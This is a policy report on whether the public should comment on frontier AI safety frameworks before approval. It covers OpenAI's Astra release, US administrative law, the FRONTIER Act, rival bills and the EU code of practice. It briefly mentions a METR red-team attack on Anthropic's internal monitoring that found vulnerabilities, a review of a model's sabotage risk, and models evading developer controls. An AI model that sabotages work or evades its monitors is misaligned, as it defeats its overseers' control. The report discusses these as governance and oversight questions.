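# Public comment on frontier AI safety frameworks before they take effect

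## What a safety framework is and what approving one would involve

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability (laws set the exact threshold by computing power, revenue or spending). A safety framework is such a company's written rules for finding, judging and reducing catastrophic risks from its models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or break into critical computer networks. American statutes call this a frontier AI framework. The company writes the framework, but most of the people who would be harmed if it proved too weak don't work there. This raises the question of whether the public should be able to examine and comment on a framework before a regulator approves it and it takes effect.

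### What the document contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared all twelve frameworks.

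All twelve frameworks described safeguards on the use of a model, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the document. Eleven covered the security of model weights, the files that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Nine gave conditions for holding back a release, and eight gave conditions for stopping development. Only seven committed the developer to tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities. This matters because a weaker test can fail to show that a model has crossed a threshold. These counts are from the end of 2025, and some developers have rewritten their frameworks since.

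### One threshold, from test to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels for each danger it tracks. A model at "High" significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise that risk. A model at "Critical" creates a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the threat models behind the levels and recommends what safeguards to require.

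In the summer of 2026, OpenAI applied its Critical level for cybersecurity to a model called Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on August 7, after internal tests, that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability. It expanded its testing and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work on stronger monitoring and containment across all stages of training. OpenAI made the finding firm on September 1. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems and without a human directing every stage.

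Because of that finding, OpenAI restricted access to the strongest cyber tools and added protections that can interrupt a user's work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that these protections may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and stop it, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI released the model on September 3, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presented it as the company's first at the Critical level. The company had taken similar steps in June 2025, when, by its own account, its models approached the High threshold for biology.

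Much of this depends on judgement about where Critical begins, which tests count as evidence, and when a risk is "sufficiently" small. Outsiders have a stake in those choices because weak safeguards leave their networks exposed and clumsy ones stop their legitimate work. The timetable matters too, since 27 days passed between "cannot rule out" and release.

It is hard to establish how far developers across the industry ask outsiders about such choices, but one assessment is discouraging. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google DeepMind's framework, whose thresholds are called "critical capability levels", at 10 per cent for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk. It found no evidence that the company had asked the public how much risk people would accept, but gave partial credit because the company drew on research and on information from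 industry forums.

### Publishing, auditing, approving

The lightest form of regulation requires a developer to publish its framework and then follow it, as California's Senate Bill 53 does. The public can read and criticise the framework, but by then it is already in use, and publication alone does not require anyone to respond to the criticism.

A second regime adds an outside auditor. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) separates reviews of whether a company follows its framework from reviews of whether the framework is adequate. The difference matters because a developer with lax rules can easily pass a compliance review. According to Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Some companies already invite outside reviewers. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report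 on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which no member of the public could have found by reading a framework. But an auditor with that kind of access works partly with confidential material, so an audit alone does not let anyone else check the reasoning.

Under an approval requirement, a framework may not take effect until a regulator decides that it is adequate. Proposals for approval in AI often apply to something other than the framework. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path in which companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually perhaps need permission to begin, as they would for a rocket launch or certain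 high-risk biological experiments. The regulator would approve individual training runs rather than the company's framework. Australia's plan of November 2026, as described in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), combines published frameworks, independent evaluation of models and a regulator with penalties. The announced duties do not include approval of the framework, but the government has not yet published a draft law.

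To approve a framework, a regulator would need a standard to measure it against and a filing that shows the evidence behind the thresholds. It would also need the power to refuse approval or attach conditions, and a procedure for amendments so that a developer could not rewrite an approved framework without further approval.

### Where the public could come in

There are four points at which a law could let the public take part:

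- when a regulator writes the general standard, the rule that says what every developer's framework must contain;
- when one developer submits its own framework;
- when that developer proposes a material change, meaning an amendment that significantly alters how the framework assesses or reduces risk;
- when the developer wants to release one particular model.

A right to comment at one of these points gives no right at the others. The general standards leave important choices open. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's law asks a developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds. Neither sets the thresholds themselves. OpenAI's High level for biology, in the version that METR examined, measured a model's help to novices against the tools available in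 2021. That baseline appears only in OpenAI's own document, so someone who thought it was wrong would have found nothing to object to in either general standard. The same is true of the choice of which dangers to cover. Google DeepMind had thresholds for harmful manipulation, while Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

Google DeepMind promises to update its framework at least once a year, so a right to comment only on the original filing could be of little use after twelve months. A reader might also accept every line of OpenAI's framework and still doubt that the safeguards on one release, Astra, were good enough. And a government can have power over a release without any review of the framework. The House FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's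 draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

### Forms of participation, and the duty to respond

Written comment is the form of public participation that takes the least effort. The agency publishes a proposal, and anyone may send in facts or arguments before a deadline. A formal protest is narrower. An objector files against a particular application and states the grounds for the agency to refuse or change it.

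A hearing with parties resembles a trial. *Informal Administrative Adjudication* (Harrington and Sheffner, 2021) explains that in the full American version, parties present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, and the adjudicator issues a decision with findings. An outsider who wants to be a party must usually ask to intervene, and the agency considers the outsider's interest and whether anyone else already represents it. Citizen groups have long wanted this role. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure and recommends improvements, observed in *Public Participation in Administrative Hearings* (1971) that without such groups, agencies hear from their own staff and from those with enough at stake to pay for a vigorous case. At a public advisory committee meeting, the agency puts the questions to outside experts instead. The audience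 can watch the argument and sometimes speak, but the agency still makes the decision.

Comments matter more when the agency has to respond to them. The US Supreme Court stated the rule for general regulations in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015), saying that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". The agency need not agree with them, but it has to give reasons, and a court can overturn a rule if the agency failed to answer a serious objection. Without this duty, an agency could collect a thousand comments on a framework and approve it unchanged without explaining why.

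The usual case for public participation has three parts. Outsiders may see problems the agency did not anticipate or solutions it did not consider. People may regard a decision as more legitimate if those it affects had a chance to be heard. And an agency that has to decide in public is easier to hold to account.

ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2025) accepts all three and sets out two of the usual objections. Participation can complicate and delay a proceeding, which is a serious problem when models change within months. It can also conflict with secrecy, since the evidence behind a framework may include trade secrets or details useful to an attacker. The remaining objection is that few people have the expertise to judge a test of a model's cyber ability, and those who can afford specialists may end up controlling the process. The Regulatory Review's *Public Engagement in Rulemaking*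 (2019) raises a similar worry that sophisticated stakeholders may dominate comment.

### General rules and single applications in US law

American federal law treats the general standard and the individual framework differently. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies act, divides most binding decisions into rulemaking and adjudication. Rulemaking typically sets future policy for a whole class of people, while adjudication settles the legal position of particular parties.

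Section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code normally requires notice and comment before an agency issues a general rule. The agency publishes its proposal or a description of the issues, considers written views from interested persons, and issues the rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose. A substantive rule must then ordinarily wait at least 30 days before it takes effect, which is longer than Astra took to get from the first warning to release. An agency can skip comment for general statements of policy or where it finds good cause, so even a general standard might not go through comment if the regulator issued it as guidance.

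Approving one developer's framework would probably be adjudication rather than rulemaking. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* defines a "license" to include an agency "approval". "Licensing" includes granting, amending or modifying a licence, so it would also cover a material change to a framework. Licensing ends in an "order", and the process of making an order is adjudication.

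Adjudication requires a formal hearing only where a statute calls for a decision on the record after an opportunity for a hearing. Most decisions lack such a statute and count as informal adjudication, for which, according to ACUS's *Administrative Procedure Act*, the APA prescribes virtually no procedures. One provision lets interested persons appear before an agency "so far as the orderly conduct of public business permits", but that is much less than public notice, a comment period and a reasoned reply. Harrington and Sheffner note that courts may not demand more than the APA, other relevant statutes or the Constitution requires, so a court cannot require comment just because it thinks comment would be wise.

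Approving one company's framework would probably not count as rulemaking under the APA, but it could, because the Act's definition of a rule includes statements of "particular applicability" and certain approvals for the future, such as approvals of rates or corporate reorganisations. In *Anaconda Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, a federal appeals court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate a single company without a trial-type hearing, partly because many other people had an interest in the outcome. A lawyer could argue that many people also have an interest in a framework meant to prevent catastrophe. Still, courts often distinguish between general and specific decisions, and a company's request for approval of its own framework looks like an application for a licence.

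ACUS would like agencies to open such decisions to the public anyway. The Regulatory Review's *Promoting Public Participation in Agency Adjudication* (2025) explains that, under ACUS's advice, routine disputes and benefit claims seldom need public participation, but notice and comment is "generally a crucial tool" for permits and licences. The test is whether the decision depends on facts of general relevance and could substantially affect people beyond the parties. Framework approval seems to meet this test. It involves facts that are partly specific to one product, such as how much a model helps a novice attacker, but also a judgement about how much help is too much, which concerns everyone.

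Agencies don't have to follow that advice, and the APA applies only to federal agencies, so a California or New York regulator would follow its own state's procedural law. If a federal statute created an approval power without mentioning public comment, the public would probably have no right to comment. Congress would have to write that right into the statute and specify whether it extends to later changes and to the release of each model.

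## United States laws and bills: frameworks are published, not approved

The most detailed bill in Congress on safety frameworks is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026, H.R. 9925). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, and its original cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill gives the public a right to comment on the general standard for frameworks, but not on an individual developer's framework, a change to that framework, or an independent verifier's plan for judging it. Outsiders could write to the government or the developer at a couple of other points, but neither would have to reply.

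### Comment on the general standard

The bill sorts companies by size. A frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers must publish a framework, and very large ones must also hire a verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough.

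A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Every regulation under the bill would have to go through notice and comment, so the public could object to a draft of those requirements. The same procedure and deadline would apply to the rules for licensing verifiers and the criteria for which changes to a framework are material. The Under Secretary would have to review the minimum requirements every year, and amendments would normally go out for comment too.

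How much a commenter could gain at this stage depends on how detailed the final requirements are. The bill requires every framework to cover certain topics, such as how the developer identifies its risk thresholds, tests models against them, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally, but it leaves the thresholds themselves to the developer. The regulations could require more than the bill does, so someone who objected to OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological risk could ask the Under Secretary to prescribe a baseline for every company. If the final rule left the choice to developers, the objector would have no later official opportunity to raise the objection.

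The schedule makes a detailed rule less likely. The Under Secretary would have to draft three sets of regulations, collect comments and answer them in about six months, while experts still disagree about how to measure the main risks. The Under Secretary might well restate the bill's list of topics and leave the hard choices for later.

### The framework itself

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of first qualifying as large if that comes later. It doesn't submit the framework for approval, and the framework can take effect before anyone reviews it.

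Changes to a framework work the same way. A developer that makes a material change has up to 30 days afterwards to publish a justification. Suppose a company loosened one of its capability thresholds on March 1. It could release a model under the looser rule on March 2, as long as it published the model report the bill requires at release, and wait until March 31 to explain the change. Critics could then criticize the explanation, but the model would have been in use for four weeks and the company would not have to respond.

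Every large developer must also hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it has followed its own framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit does not assess whether the framework is adequate.

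Two provisions do let members of the public contact developers or the government. The report that accompanies a new model must explain how individuals can contact the developer. The Under Secretary must also set up a confidential channel for anyone to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model. The Under Secretary "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

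### Who judges whether a framework is adequate

Under the bill, independent verification organizations, which are private bodies licensed by the Under Secretary, judge whether the very large developers' frameworks and safeguards are adequate. To get a licence, an applicant submits a plan describing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use to assess a developer's framework and safeguards, how it would prescribe corrective action, and how its methods would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate.

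The document that needs approval under the bill is the verifier's plan, which may matter more than its name suggests because of the standard the verifier has to apply. A verifier decides whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Tests can inform that comparison, but someone still has to decide how much benefit would justify a given chance of mass casualties. People outside the industry have as much standing as anyone to argue about that, but the bill would give them no right to see the plan or comment on it before the Under Secretary approved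 it.

The bill requires procedures for forming expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, which would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. It doesn't say who would sit on the panels or whether they would meet in public. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires outside advisers to federal agencies to hold open meetings, might apply. Even then, the public would hear about the verifier's qualifications and methods, because no panel would review a developer's framework.

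The Under Secretary could open the process further without new legislation. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write the procedures for licence applications, and it does not forbid a comment period on each plan. Those procedures must themselves go through notice and comment, so outsiders could ask at that stage for a comment period on each plan, citing ACUS's advice that agencies should use notice and comment for licences. But the Under Secretary would decide whether to include one, and a later Under Secretary could propose to drop it.

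The developer must give a licensed verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems, which is far more than any commenter would get. The verifier reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether that is enough. An unfavourable opinion doesn't by itself suspend the framework or stop a release. How much force the arrangement has will depend on regulations, not yet written, that must specify when corrective action becomes mandatory.

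Verifiers are useful because they can examine evidence that a company could never publish, and can return to it as models change. But they could grow too close to the few companies that hire them. The bill addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules, an annual report to Congress on the verifiers' independence, and the loss of a licence if models a verifier has passed turn out to be inadequately protected. It also gives licensed verifiers immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. The immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the work, but it removes one of the few ways an injured outsider could challenge a verifier's judgement.

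### What the public may read

A developer may redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, its "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A large part of a framework describes risk-prevention mechanisms, so a developer that read the phrase broadly could redact much of it. The developer would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the removed text for five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

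The rules for verifiers' reports are somewhat stricter. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and may redact only what is reasonably necessary. The Attorney General or a participating state attorney general who thinks a redaction is too broad may ask the Under Secretary to review it, and the Under Secretary has 30 days to decide. Researchers and journalists have no such right. The bill also exempts verifiers' reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. The bill provides no similar review of redactions to the framework itself, although the Under Secretary may write rules about how developers must justify them.

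These limits would matter if Congress later added a comment stage. People can say little of use about whether a threshold is set correctly if they know it exists but can't see the test for whether a model has crossed it.

### Emergency orders

The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which requires a preliminary finding and lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. A final order requires written findings, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only on new findings. Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day.

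Only the developer has a right to be heard. It can ask for an expedited hearing within ten days, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order, and it can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, but doesn't have to publish provisional ones. Congress receives copies of both within three days.

Omitting public comment makes sense here, since a month-long comment period would defeat the purpose of an emergency order. But the emergency power can't replace review of frameworks, because it covers risks that are "present or impending". A framework that sets its thresholds too high may cause no visible danger until a model has passed the point where stronger safeguards should have begun.

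### State laws

The main state laws also rely on publication. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and gives them 30 days to publish a justification for a material change, the same period as in the federal bill. The state doesn't approve the framework or take public comments on it. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California's law and New York's, the RAISE Act, already require developers to publish a safety framework, test their models and summarise the results. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual compliance audits. It is less certain that the New York and Illinois laws have no public comment stage, because that conclusion is based on their similarity to California's law rather than on their exact wording.

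In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for California's SB 53 alongside its own long-standing policy. He takes this as evidence that a company will, if necessary, file one document for the law and keep another "for real". This criticism of the law is a little unfair, since the filed document is the one the law obliges the company to follow. Still, if a regulator invited comments only on the filed document, the public could end up commenting on a text that affects the company's decisions less than its long-standing policy does.

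As first introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have had the state's Attorney General designate private verifiers to certify AI models, after judging whether each applicant's plan would keep risks acceptably low. The FRONTIER Act's licensing scheme closely resembles this process. Legislators later reworked SB 813, so whether outsiders may comment before the state designates a verifier depends on the final wording.

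The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the bill aims to override. The second area covers requirements that a developer obtain "approval" as a condition of training or releasing a model. The bill does not create a stage for reviewing frameworks and hearing from the public before approving them, and states probably could not create one either.

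### The rival proposals in Washington

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites an October 16 Politico report, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Only Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

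The draft bill gives the final decision to a court, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary issues the order and a court reviews it afterwards. The draft is also narrower than what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June. He wanted a government agency able to block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risk, and he included automated research among the risks that outside testers should examine, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reported. The public has no part in the procedure as reported. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, an approach that Democrats have resisted, according to The News International.

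In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a different approach. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes a "duty of care" that would require companies to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in court. According to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. This would leave more of the judgement to the government than the FRONTIER Act, which uses private verifiers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would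 let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the negotiators had published no text by September 14 and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Without a text, nobody outside the talks could tell whether the public would have a role.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework on October 7. As MeriTalk describes it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write risk-based standards for dangerous systems, and independent audits would then verify that developers met federal safeguards before releasing a model. Of the proposals made before Amodei's November essay, this comes closest to approval in advance, although the approval would cover the model and its safeguards rather than the company's framework. People could challenge AI-influenced decisions in areas such as employment, health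 care and credit, but this right would not extend to a developer's thresholds. MeriTalk's account mentions no public comment on individual audits.

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation, which he called an early outline. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives a detailed account of them:

- Developers would have to assess risks before releasing a model, and also when they start training a new one or using it internally.
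- A government agency or authorised third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block release, training or internal use if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
- A developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
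- Models that reached certain levels of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could block training or deployment if they didn't.

This gives the authorities more power than Anthropic's October draft and covers earlier stages of development. Amodei also now wants federal law to be mostly a floor that states can build on. But public comment isn't among the five principles, and officials and evaluators with privileged access would check a company's work. thezvi asks who decides what the risk assessments must contain and whether they are good enough, and the same question applies to the standards in the fifth principle. The public could normally comment on those standards if an agency set them by regulation, but probably not if the agency negotiated them with each company.

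The waiting period is meant to prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement, and to give researchers time to study a new model. It wouldn't in itself delay the model's release. But the head of a frontier developer is asking for a legal delay that could easily fit a 30-day comment period, which weakens the common objection that AI development moves too quickly for public comment. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself, which would be too short for much public comment.

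### Supporters, critics and the state of play in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page Great American AI Act and asked experts and the public for feedback before introducing it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026). The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) reported in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labour groups criticised that provision. The July bill would override a narrower set of state laws, but its text sets no end date for the override.

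The sponsors argue that the bill protects people from catastrophe, gives companies one set of national rules, and burdens only a handful of developers. It has some enthusiastic support from the other party. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, as saying, "We need to get Jay's legislation done."

The strongest objection to company-written frameworks came in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause. They asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards, to require independent audits, and to let states go further. They didn't ask in the letter for public comment on frameworks, but their main demand would partly have a similar effect. The more of the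 important choices a federal agency makes by regulation, instead of leaving them to companies' frameworks, the more would have to go through notice and comment.

In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made a related criticism of OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation. It found that the proposal specified how state law would be overridden in far more detail than how thresholds would be defined, what methods of measurement would be used or which institutions would assess companies. If Congress passed a law with those gaps, much would depend on who filled them and whether anyone else could comment.

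Other critics think all of this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar of Texas and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI outright, and Casar repeated that demand in response to Amodei's essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A better procedure for reviewing frameworks would not meet that demand.

None of the frontier safety proposals described here was close to becoming law at the start of December. Saxena reported that in September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a floor vote in December was possible. The bill had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

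Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Citing Politico, they add that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. The reported changes do not include public comment on frameworks. But the narrower override might leave states free to require approval of frameworks and to hear from the public first.

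President Trump remains an obstacle to any of these bills. He said in September that existing powers were adequate, which Business Standard took as an indication that he wouldn't sign new AI rules. The Democratic majorities fall short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto, so a federal law would require either his signature or many Republican votes.

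## The European Union: a code drafted with outsiders, frameworks assessed in private

The European Union already has the kind of detailed general standard that the FRONTIER Act would ask the Commerce Department to write, and more than a thousand outsiders took part in drafting it. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives them a way to meet that duty, and its Safety and Security chapter lists what a safety framework must contain. Each developer writes its own framework and gives the full text to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The public gets a summary at most, and the framework can take effect without the Office's approval.

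### Writing the code

The AI Office called for participants on July 30, 2024. The opening meeting on September 30 was open only to eligible people who had signed up by August 25, according to the European Commission, and nearly 1,000 attended. They came from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and national governments. Thirteen independent experts, whom the Office appointed as chairs and vice-chairs, drafted the code with the help of four working groups.

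The chairs began with almost 430 responses to a consultation. The Commission published the first draft on November 14, 2024, and BABL AI's *EU Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that stakeholders could send written feedback through an online platform until November 28. The working groups met the week after publication. According to the European Commission, participants could comment aloud, question the chairs and answer the chairs' questions in polls. The second draft came out on December 19, with comments due on January 15, 2025. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave people until March 30 to comment. The Commission had planned to finish in May but published the final code on July 10, three weeks before the AI Act's rules for these models began to apply.

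By the end, the European Commission counted over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. In one respect this was better than an ordinary American comment period, because people could see whether the next draft had dealt with their objection and try again if it hadn't. But it was less open in another. The survey for feedback on the third draft went to registered participants and observers, so someone who first noticed a problem in March 2025 had missed the sign-up date by more than six months. (The number of participants did grow after the opening meeting, so the Office may have let some people in late, or it may have counted people who only answered the consultation.)

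Companies that make the models also had their own workshops, which the European Commission lists separately from the working groups. In its closing message to participants, reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office reported 18 working group meetings and plenaries with all categories of stakeholder. If those 18 are among the Commission's 40 workshops, up to 22 sessions were for narrower groups, though the two figures may cover different things.

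In a separate workshop, a company could tell the chairs that a requirement was unworkable when nobody was there to dispute it. The argument for these workshops is that the companies would have to carry out the measures, and they know things about their own testing that they won't discuss in front of competitors. Publishing a summary of each workshop would let others reply. It is unclear how much the public could learn about the drafting. Someone used the website AsktheEU to request lists of the organisations and experts who took part in each round, which suggests that this person couldn't find them.

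The imbalance may have grown since then. The working groups ended when the code came out, so participants who didn't sign it no longer have a regular meeting with the regulator. The companies that signed have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, where they still meet regularly to discuss what the code means and how to apply it consistently.

### What changed between drafts

The third draft left out key performance indicators, which would have given everyone the same measures for checking whether a company was keeping its commitments. The chairs told participants not to expect any in the final version either, and tightened the reporting commitments instead. As a result, some of the checking depends on reports that mostly go to the AI Office rather than on measures that anyone could have applied. The number of commitments for the most advanced models fell from 16 in the third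 draft to 10 in the final chapter. This may not have weakened the code, since the chairs could have merged some commitments.

It is hard to tell who asked for either change. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs credit feedback from "providers, civil society, and independent experts" and mention difficult trade-offs, but they don't connect any particular change to any one group. A participant could compare two drafts and see that a provision had been removed, but might not be given the reasons that an American agency would have had to give.

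One request is easier to trace because it came from the chairs themselves, who asked the Commission to commit to reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. The Commission now promises to review the code at least every two years.

The drafting did settle at least one matter that companies had previously decided for themselves, which was what risks to assess. Every signatory must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which some earlier voluntary frameworks left out. The drafting therefore gave outsiders a chance in 2024 and 2025 to argue about which risks a framework should cover, but not about where each company set its thresholds.

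### One framework under the finished code

Suppose a company that has signed the code wants to release a new model on Monday, March 22, 2027. Under the final chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, its framework must describe:

- when the company will run lighter tests during development, and why at those points;
- the risk tiers and other criteria it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable, with its reasons;
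- the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- when it expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has reached so far;
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead, and if so how;
- who in the company is responsible for each part of managing the risks;
- how it will update the framework.

The item about outsiders only requires a company to say "whether" outside input affects its decisions, so a company could comply by stating that none does. The chapter's introductory recitals recognise the importance of involving "expert or lay representatives of civil society", but none of the measures on adopting a framework requires the company to consult them on it.

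METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a filled-in version might look like. A model reaches its imaginary developer's cyber tier when it can solve half of the hacking problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must protect the weights well enough to stop most attackers from stealing them. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want to use the model's advanced cyber abilities. METR notes that the code does not prescribe this tier or these safeguards, and that the safeguards may not be enough.

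The company must "confirm" its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model covered by these rules, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. In this example, the last possible date is March 8. Confirmation doesn't require a regulator's approval. A framework counts as confirmed once it has the approvals required under "applicable governance procedures", and the company itself describes how it will determine that. The AI Office gets access to the unredacted text within five business days of confirmation, so by March 15. If the company uses all the time allowed, the Office has one week to read the framework before the release, which would leave very little time for public comment even if the Office wanted to invite it.

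The company must also send the Office a report on the model itself, normally by the day of release. It must include the relevant test results, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation and any available reports by outside evaluators. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided that the company sends an interim report without delay. The Office therefore gets much better evidence than the public would have, but some of it may arrive only after people are already using the model.

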